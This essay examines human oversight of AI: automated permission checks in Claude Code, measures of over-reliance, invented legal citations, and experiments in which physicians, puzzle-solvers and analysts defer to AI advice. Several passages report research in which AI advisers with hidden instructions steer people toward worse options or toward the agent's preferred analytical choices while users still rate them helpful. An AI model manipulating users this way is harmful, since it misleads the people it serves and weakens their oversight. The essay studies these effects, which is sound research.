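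With manual approval, the programmer is in the loop for each command that needs permission. With the automated check, most commands run unless the check blocks them, and the programmer is on the loop, able to interrupt. The programmer still has to decide when the agent prompts them for a decision. Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Some companies, such as Adobe and Nuro, have also kept a review at the end, where engineers check the finished pull request instead of each step that led to it.

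Errors should be easier to catch in that later review than at a permission prompt, because the engineer has fewer things to approve, each one matters more, and the engineer can run tests before deciding. But the review comes too late if a command has already deleted something or sent data outside the company.

Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that most other Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. In recent versions of Claude Code, terminal and VS Code sessions now use the check by default on every plan.

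The company still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. This advice is defensible even though the company has just measured human detection at 14%, because an engineer who switches to manual approval for one risky change knows that something could go wrong and has not just clicked through 50 harmless prompts. The advice to use manual approval for unfamiliar code is harder to defend, because users are least able to tell a dangerous command from a safe one when they don't know the code.

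The evidence is less clear on how well people supervise an agent by interrupting it. In February 2026, before the default changed, Anthropic interpreted experienced users' more frequent interruptions, in about 9% of turns, as a sign of active monitoring. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". A turn that never pauses for approval may also run longer, which gives the user more time to interrupt it.

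Some human involvement was found in 87% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's developer API in the simplest tasks, compared with 67% in the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified them as having human involvement. Anthropic's explanation for the difference is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

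Agents make up for part of this by stopping themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to get approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. These pauses help only when the agent recognises that it needs help, so they won't stop an agent that is confident but about to delete the wrong folder.

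Defenders of lighter supervision can fairly cite the August experiment against a rule that people must approve every command. To show that users who watch and interrupt are an adequate replacement, they would also need those users' detection rate. That rate can't be calculated from the 9% interruption rate without a count of the turns that needed interrupting. The experiment didn't measure it either, because Anthropic planted dangerous commands only in sessions where a prompt asked the tester to decide.

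## What counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output that the user should have rejected, while under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. An adviser who approves the wrong letter about the part-time job has let an error through, but hasn't necessarily relied on the system too much, because the adviser may have had no way to spot the mistake.

| | The user accepts it | The user rejects it |
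|---|---|---|
| The output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The output is wrong | Over-reliance, if the user should have rejected it | Appropriate rejection |

Experimenters usually count every acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance, whether or not the person could have checked it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) do this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. The method is practical in a laboratory, where the researchers know the answers and can give participants the means to find them. Outside the laboratory, it would class a claimant as over-reliant for believing something she had no way to check.

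Researchers also disagree about the names. When a user starts with a wrong answer and then takes the AI's correct advice, the outcome is "correct AI reliance" in one of the schemes that the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares, and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

### Trust, complacency, bias and persuasion

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides following the advice is still the best option. The two are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own ratings of how much they relied on an AI system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its recommendations. The benefits office would therefore learn little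 about what its advisers approve by surveying them about trust.

Complacency is failing to keep watch because one expects nothing to go wrong. An adviser who stops opening letters is complacent even in a week when every letter is correct and no over-reliance occurs. Automation bias is siding with the system despite contrary evidence, as when the adviser reads the rule, sees that it conflicts with the letter, and goes with the letter anyway. Either can lead to over-reliance, but so can an impossible workload, which is the office's fault rather than a flaw in the adviser's thinking.

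Accepting an answer is not over-reliance if the user has good reasons that come from something other than the system's output. For example, the adviser might doubt a letter, open the official rule, find that it supports the letter and approve it. This is not over-reliance, even if the government changed the rule that morning and the website is out of date.

Users can over-rely on an AI when they already like its answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. People can also check an answer without testing it independently. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some of them verified the answer with the same chatbot that had given it.

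### Two rates instead of one

To find out whether advice misled someone, a researcher needs to know what that person would have answered without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide, show them the AI's advice, and let them decide again. They ignore cases where the person and the AI agreed at the start, since nobody can tell whom the person relied on. From the rest they calculate two rates:

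- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = the cases in which the person started wrong, received right advice and switched to it, divided by all cases in which the person started wrong and received right advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = the cases in which the person started right, received wrong advice and kept their own answer, divided by all cases in which the person started right and received wrong advice.

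Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who judged the system's advice perfectly would score 1 on each. Suppose an adviser answers 200 yes-or-no questions about whether a change will affect someone's payments, first alone and then with the system's answer on screen.

| Adviser's first answer | System's answer | Questions | What the adviser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | Keeps the answer |
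| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches in 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | Keeps own answer in 12, switches in 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer |

RAIR is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, and RSR is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. The adviser gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one 18 times. Vasconcelos and colleagues' measure would give a different figure, 70%, because the adviser ended up agreeing with 28 of the system's 40 wrong answers, including 10 that the adviser would have got wrong anyway.

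The adviser's final answer matches the system's in 178 of the 200 cases, an agreement rate of 89%. A colleague with the same agreement rate might have accepted all 160 right answers and 18 of the 40 wrong ones, or 138 right answers and all 40 wrong ones. The share of wrong answers accepted could therefore be anywhere from 45% to 100%. Approval rates, such as the 97% for Claude Code's permission prompts, also don't show what share of the wrong outputs users accepted.

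Total accuracy also doesn't show how often advice leads to new errors. The adviser was right 150 times alone and 162 times with advice, while the system alone was right 160 times. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either on their own, and this adviser's reliance meets that definition. But 18 people got a wrong answer when the adviser would have been right without help. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that one could also judge appropriateness ethically, and those 18 errors matter for a public office that answers to each claimant.

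The two rates can move separately or in opposite directions. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 30% to 39% and left RSR about the same, at 69% compared with 72%. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher RAIR than feature-based explanations, but lower RSR than no explanation. A combined score can also improve without any fall in over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people rejected wrong advice no more often.

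Both rates can be calculated only if the user gave an answer before seeing the advice, and a claimant who asks a chatbot usually hasn't. Asking her to answer first could also change the reliance being measured, because people who commit to an answer before seeing advice may treat the advice more critically.

A low RAIR isn't always a fault either, because a sensible policy can lead people to reject advice that turns out to be right. Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, which is no better than chance. Participants who got the advice without explanations were 55.5% accurate before it and 53.9% after it, so as a group they would have done slightly better to ignore the AI altogether. Yet they rejected right advice in 70% of the cases that RAIR counts, which by itself would look like severe under-reliance.

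### When it is reasonable not to check

The same reasoning can excuse people who accept wrong answers. If a system is usually right and checking is costly, leaving some outputs unchecked may be the best use of a person's time. A check is worth making only if

*c* < *e* × *d* × *h*

where *c* is the cost of the check, *e* the error rate, *d* the detection rate and *h* the harm avoided by catching an error.

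Suppose an adviser whose time costs £24 an hour spends five minutes reading a letter from the benefits office, so the check costs £2. The letter has a 3% chance of containing a serious error, the adviser catches 60% of such errors, and an error that gets through leaves the claimant with a debt of £2,000. The expected benefit of reading the letter is 0.03 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £36, or 18 times the cost. If the adviser also holds back 5% of correct letters and each delay costs someone £20, these false alarms add only about £1 to the cost of each check.

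If a better system makes serious errors in 3 letters per 1,000, the benefit of reading each letter falls to £3.60, against a cost of £3 including false alarms, so reading is only just worthwhile. At 1 in 1,000, the benefit is £1.20 and the adviser should stop reading the letters. Even at the original 3% error rate, letters that can do little damage aren't worth checking. If a wrong appointment time costs a claimant £50, checking the letter is worth 90p and costs at least £2.

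An adviser who follows this rule will approve every wrong appointment letter. An experimenter who counted acceptances of wrong letters would record 100% over-reliance, even though the adviser had no good reason to look for those errors. Defenders of lighter supervision can therefore weaken premise 3 to require only that users check where it is worth the effort.

### Do people weigh costs and benefits?

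The weaker premise is that people check more when checking takes little effort or errors have serious consequences. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

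When people weren't shown the route, they accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Showing the route made no detectable difference on the easy and medium mazes, but on the hardest, a 50-by-50 grid where following a line is much less work than solving the maze, it reduced over-reliance. People over-relied more when the route was written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it was drawn, and about as much as when they had no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the drawn line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong exit.

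People also over-relied less when they were paid more for correct answers. In the fourth study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and over-reliance was lower at the higher rate. The inequality may explain this. With a 20% error rate, a perfect check was worth an average of 0.2 cents at the lower bonus and 10 cents at the higher one. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, people would earn those sums in 0.6 seconds and 30 seconds.

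In the last study, participants could give up part of a reward for an easier task. They valued the drawn route more than written directions, and valued it more when the maze was harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable feature of human thinking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues show that people respond to effort and rewards, but not that they strike the right balance. Someone who reads twice as many letters when the stakes rise tenfold may still be reading far too few. The mazes were also a favourable test, because a route through a wall is obviously wrong, while a wrong earnings limit looks just like a right one. The researchers caution that their results may not extend to high stakes or to open-ended outputs such as text.

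Later experiments give the account mixed support. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers while explanations increased it, as one would expect if sources make answers easier to check and explanations only make them more convincing. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for correct answers made them more accurate and less willing to rely on AI advice, but they were still less willing to admit not knowing than people without the AI.

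*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found the opposite effect with 52 people who diagnosed a fictional bone disease in computer-generated creatures. They first worked alone and later saw advice that was right on 28 of the 40 images. One group heard that the disease was mild and that a bonus of £1.50 was at risk. The other heard that it was life-threatening, with £4.50 at risk and a stricter standard of accuracy. The second group took longer over each decision but over-relied more. Its median RSR was 33%, compared with 42% in the first group, although this particular difference fell just short of statistical significance.

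The inequality can explain why extra effort brought no improvement. If people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one however long they look, *d* is close to zero and raising *h* doesn't help. But the inequality doesn't explain why people did worse. Johnson suggests that people who could not confirm their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps because this spread the responsibility. The study was small, but it should worry anyone who hopes users will be most careful when the stakes are high.

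### How the calculation goes wrong

Users rarely know the error rate. An adviser who reads 20 letters at the office's rates (3% wrong, 60% of errors caught) has a 70% chance of noticing no serious error. If the adviser concludes that only 1 letter in 1,000 is wrong, a check seems worth £1.20 instead of £36. An adviser who stops reading for that reason gets no further evidence to correct the estimate.

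An average error rate can mislead too. Yang and Ma cite earlier findings that professionals who use AI fail more often near the limits of their expertise. *e* may be higher and *d* lower than average there.

An adviser who knew every number could still reasonably make the wrong decision for the claimant, because the adviser does not owe the £2,000. If the worst an adviser expects is a complaint, and they would pay £50 to avoid it, reading the letter is worth 90p to the adviser and £36 to the claimant. The participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study had no such conflict, because they lost their own bonus when they accepted a wrong exit.

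Several people can also each sensibly decide not to check, so that nobody does. Suppose 3% of letters contain an error, each error costs £500, and three employees see each letter before it goes out. Each can catch 60% of errors, and reading a letter costs £2. If only one person checks, reading saves an average of £9 per letter. But if the other two have already read the letter and miss errors independently, only about 1 letter in 200 is still wrong, and a third reading saves £1.44, less than it costs. Anyone who believes the other two are checking is therefore right to skip the letter. If all three believe this, nobody reads the letters, and the full 3% with errors go out with three approvals.

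The calculation for one letter also leaves out what advisers learn by checking. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which follow a pattern that people can learn to recognise. If the system has an outdated earnings limit, an adviser who catches the mistake once and reports it protects everyone who would have received the same wrong figure. Skipping any one check may be defensible, but when advisers skip many, the office loses its best chance of finding the pattern.

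### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Lawyers who file citations invented by AI are a difficult case for the cost-benefit account. Anyone can look up a citation in minutes, sometimes with free tools, and the person who fails to check bears the penalty. Yet the practice has continued since 2023, when a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

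The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions about such material. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported 690 cases in mid-December 2025, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The quarterly number fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. If he is right, the fall reflects a lower error rate and does not show that lawyers are checking more.

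The total in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a poor guide to how often people skip the check. It counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out invented material that courts never noticed and lawyers who looked up the citations and removed the false ones. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They may not know how to check a citation or that they need to.

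For a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour, spending five minutes looking up a citation costs $25, and the search will almost always expose a case that doesn't exist. If every invented citation drew a $3,000 fine, checking would be worthwhile when more than 1 citation in 120 is invented. If courts catch and fine only a tenth of them, the threshold rises to 1 in 12. Counting the damage to the client or the lawyer's reputation would lower it, as would harsher penalties. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer over four invented cases, though the court was also punishing dishonesty about them and other misconduct, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney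 Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

A defender of the account can say that these lawyers thought invented citations were much rarer than they are. That may well be true, but almost any failure to check looks rational if we can assume a suitable belief, which makes the account hard to refute. Court decisions seldom establish what a lawyer believed about error rates. The cases do show that some professionals fail to check even when checking is easy and the penalty is severe. They don't show that lawyers in general fail to weigh the effort of checking against the risk, since the database would look much the same if nearly all of them checked.

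Sharing the work doesn't guarantee a check either. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers at fault for one brief with AI-generated authorities and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility. Checking 30 citations at five minutes each takes two and a half hours, which is much harder to find just before a deadline than on an ordinary afternoon.

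An English judgment of 29 October 2026, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, shows what can happen when someone else stands to suffer. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) sets out the history. Police had arrested a boy, now 14, over an offence he allegedly committed at 11, and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to charge him. His solicitors asked for a review, and on 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution. The prosecutor's written record of that decision referred three times to a Court of Appeal case that does not exist. Six days later, the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision to continue.

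The CPS disclosed the record on 7 October, and the boy's lawyers then discovered that the case was fictitious. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not changed the outcome. The Guardian understands that the citation appeared in an AI response during an internet search. This was not the CPS's first fictitious case, according to Rose (2026) in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. The false citation went undetected through a second official's confirmation and more than five months on file, until it reached people with a strong reason to look it up.

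Scientists also skip the quick step of checking that a reference exists. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them, so authors who counted on a later reader to check were often mistaken.

Looking up a citation also catches only the crudest errors. Hicks describes AI mistakes in legal work that range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. The five-minute search can show that a case exists, but the lawyer has to read the judgment to find out whether it supports the argument.

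## What users do when the AI is wrong or merely has a preference

Court decisions cover only the invented citations that someone eventually looked up. Experiments are a better test of premise 3, that the user does check, because researchers know which outputs are wrong and can count how often people accept them.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 German-speaking physicians, 18 of them still in their final year of medical school, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system recommended an answer for each sound, and the physicians read beforehand that it had been 96% accurate in testing. But the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last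 ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system had broken down.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where every recommendation was wrong. Each sound had only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation meant choosing the right answer. Their detection rate in the last block was therefore also 58%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

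In the first block, the physicians did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three, they did better than the AI, so they must have caught some of its errors, but they would have done better still without it. Half of them answered both before and after seeing the recommendation. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to have caused the decline. From the second block onwards, these first answers were also more accurate than the answers physicians gave with the AI's help. Schlicker and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures.

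Few physicians noticed that the system had become less reliable. Six of the 48 reported it after the experiment, so a hospital that waited for its physicians to report such a fault would have heard from one in eight. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported it.

### Who is wrong when the two disagree?

The physicians had some excuse for deferring to the AI. Suppose a physician working alone classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly and makes mistakes independently of the AI. If the AI really is 96% accurate, the two disagree on about 22% of the sounds, and the AI is right in 86% of those disagreements. A physician who believes the advertised accuracy should therefore usually side with the AI when they disagree.

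As the AI gets worse, the physician has to settle more disagreements, and a larger share of them correctly, just to do as well as they would alone:

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in 10 sounds | Share the physician must settle correctly to stay at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 | 31% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 73% |
| 50% | 5 | 80% |
| 0% | 8 | 100% |

The rising number of disagreements is a warning. Physicians who committed to an answer first were best placed to notice it, because they could compare their answer with the recommendation every time. Yet only eight of the 24 in this group reported the decline when asked, compared with ten of the 24 who saw the recommendation first. The physicians who answered first lost confidence in their initial answers, although those answers were no less accurate than before.

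When a physician and the AI disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. These physicians had a published accuracy for the AI and no feedback on their own answers, so they could easily conclude that the mistake was theirs when it was the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest, along similar lines, that the 96% figure led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI.

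The researchers had expected people who answered first to resist wrong recommendations better, but in the last block they did worse, with 52% correct compared with 65% in the other group. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. Over the whole experiment the two groups hardly differed. The result doesn't support the idea that answering first protects people, but it doesn't establish that it harms them.

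A laboratory test like this could understate or overstate how well physicians notice an AI's errors in practice. A real physician can examine the patient and order another test, which might expose a wrong recommendation. But few real faults would take a system from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower decline would be harder to notice.

### Wrong answers that take seconds to check

Judging a faint murmur is difficult, so the physicians' misses may reflect a failure of premise 2 (that the user can tell good outputs from bad ones) as much as of premise 3. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that are much easier to check. The classic puzzle of this type asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The right answer is five cents. The answer that first comes to mind is ten cents, but then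 the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

In the first of their three experiments, 359 people answered seven such puzzles. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. The chatbot gave the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer on the others. People with access to it consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 80% of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

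The 80% overstates the harm, because many people fall for the tempting answer without any help. The fairer comparison is between the randomly assigned groups:

| What people had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| A chatbot with the right answer | 71.0% |
| A chatbot with the wrong answer | 31.5% |

If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, every 100 consultations that returned a wrong answer reduced the number of users' correct answers by about 27, while every 100 that returned a right answer increased it by about 46.

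Surrender even raised accuracy on average. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, yet people with access to it got roughly 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for people without it. On these figures, access would lower average accuracy only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 64% of the time. The threshold is this high because the puzzles are designed to fool people. An adviser who knows the benefit rules would get far more than 46% right alone, and so would become less accurate by following even a system much more accurate than this chatbot.

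People did not know which of their answers the chatbot had made worse. Those with access to it were more confident than those without (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not reliably fall as they received more wrong answers.

In the third experiment, just over half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They caught many more of the chatbot's errors, rejecting 42% of its wrong answers when they consulted it, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling right from wrong, not simply more suspicious. Their sensitivity, measured as d′ in signal detection theory, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the control group.

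Wrong answers still hurt the rewarded group's accuracy. The group solved 64% of the puzzles they had to answer without the chatbot, but only 46% of those on which it was wrong. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time. They rejected its answer and got the puzzle right 20% of the time, and replaced its answer with a different wrong one the remaining 7%.

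Professionals have also followed wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians completed 20 hours of training that covered how to spot a model's errors. They then worked through six diagnostic cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

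AI-Rx concludes that the physicians anchored on confident recommendations despite their training, and that better education is not the solution. The trial supports the first conclusion better than the second. All 44 physicians had received the training, so the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without it. It also compared faulty advice with error-free advice but had no group working alone, so it cannot show whether the faulty advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

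People may still be satisfied after getting bad advice. In an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 233 people rated options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each set had one best option under the scenario's constraints, but some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse one. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), these advisers raised the odds that people would prefer an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. The shift reached 38 percentage points in financial scenarios and 20 in emotional ones.

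Most participants still called the misaligned advisers helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 86.5% called one of them helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral adviser. If the benefits office monitored only the thumbs-up ratings for its chatbot in version C, it could miss a similar problem for months.

### When both options are defensible

In all these experiments, one answer was right or at least better than the others, but much professional work offers several reasonable choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work the agent writes code and runs numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

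In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a treatment or programme. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how its advice service affected farms' productivity, then recommend either extending the service to every farm or ending it.

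The analysis involved four decisions on which competent analysts could differ. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

- Measure productivity by crop yield per hectare, or by yield relative to operating costs.
- Compare farms by adjusting for differences in their levels, or by comparing how much each group changed over time.
- Assess the whole membership, or only the farms enrolled in the service.
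- Give every farm equal weight, or weight farms by how much they produce.

For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

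Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip had picked that option, so participants deciding for themselves would have matched it half the time. The 86% therefore implies that participants followed the agent in 72% of decisions and matched it by chance in half of the other 28%.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if their agent favoured it, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.069). But the four earlier coin flips had already shaped the evidence. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and a different measure or weighting can move an estimate across such a threshold. In an analysis they had not planned, Herdagdelen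 and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the four coin flips alone, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common recommendation.

None of this counts as over-reliance in the usual sense, because both options were defensible. Measures such as relative self-reliance can't be calculated without a right answer. A manager who reviewed the analyses for mistakes could approve every one, even though the coin flip had determined most of their content.

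This gap affects the whole argument for lighter supervision, because the argument's premises are about errors. Suppose a claimant could reasonably take a part-time job now or finish a training course first. If the benefits office's chatbot always presents the case for the job, thousands of claimants may take one, even if every answer is correct and each claimant checks the facts.

Outside the experiment, the agent's side isn't assigned at random, and a model's usual preference may be the same for everyone. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers didn't assign it a side. Teams that use the same model could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a "false consensus".

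The deference may still have been worthwhile. A much smaller comparison group worked without an agent, and 55% of their analyses contained serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without it and 65 with it, according to IT之家. An organisation might well accept somebody else's choice between two sound methods if it also gets far fewer unsound ones, provided it knows that it is giving up that choice.

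The trial has limits. The researchers told the agent to take sides, and an agent that set out both options evenly might have had less influence. They used one task with synthetic data, in a field new to the participants, and registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The main result is still hard to dismiss, because coin flips determined which side the agent took, independently of the participants and the data. Anthropic also had little commercial reason to exaggerate an effect that casts doubt on how people use its product.

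### Persuaded, or going along?

When asked afterwards, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Participants who repeated the agent's argument may not have been persuaded by it, since they needed a reason to defend their choice and the agent had supplied one. How they worked is better evidence that many simply went along with the agent. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77%, the agent stated its preference before they had stated theirs, and many of them probably had no view at that point.

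However, participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The agent's disagreement made switching 53 percentage points more likely than its agreement did. Persuasion explains this more naturally than indifference does, although people may also give up a view to avoid an argument.

People who go along with an AI can end up persuaded by it. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their initial position. Some believed that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many of them described an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to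 change it. If the analysts felt the same way, they may have left the agent's argument unchallenged and then come to believe it.

Testing analysts later without the agent would help to separate the two explanations. An analyst whom the agent had persuaded to weight farms by production should make the same choice in a similar analysis a week later, while one who merely went along might not. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave the question open. The answer matters in practice because someone who went along may only need a reason to stop and think, while someone persuaded by one side of the case needs to hear the other.

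Whichever explanation is right, an organisation can't measure the influence by asking people about it. The neuroscience magazine The Transmitter describes an older experiment, without AI, that found a similar result. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices, which swayed both groups about equally. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

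### Do people and AI do better together?

An organisation choosing between the three versions of the benefits office needs to know how well people and the system perform together. For some years the main evidence has been a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which combined 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something. Pairs tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them tested systems quite unlike today's language models.

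Later results fit parts of this pattern. In the first block of the heart-sound study, the AI was right 90% of the time, but the physicians using it were right only 81% of the time. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of severe stenosis. The cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases without the AI and only slightly fewer with it. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements looks less alarming, and these errors persisted despite the AI's correct output.

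The cardiologists read scans faster and more consistently with the AI, but a patient with a severe narrowing would have had a better chance of a correct diagnosis if the cardiologist had deferred to it. This is under-reliance, a drawback that defenders of human approval seldom consider.

The later blocks of the heart-sound study contradict the pattern. The physicians were better than the AI in those blocks, which should have favoured the combination, but they did worse with the AI than alone. People can only benefit from being more accurate than a system if they know they are, and these physicians had good reason to think the AI was better, which may explain the result.

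Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The first requires the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the second requires them to do no worse than the person alone. The physicians failed to meet the first standard in the opening block and the second in the other three. Which standard suits the benefits office depends on the alternative to version A. If the office would otherwise send the letters unread, advisers are worth having whenever they improve on the system. If advisers would otherwise write every letter themselves, the office should compare advisers using the system with advisers working alone.

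### What changed the outcome

Expertise helped most when people could recognise the right answer for themselves. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
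|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

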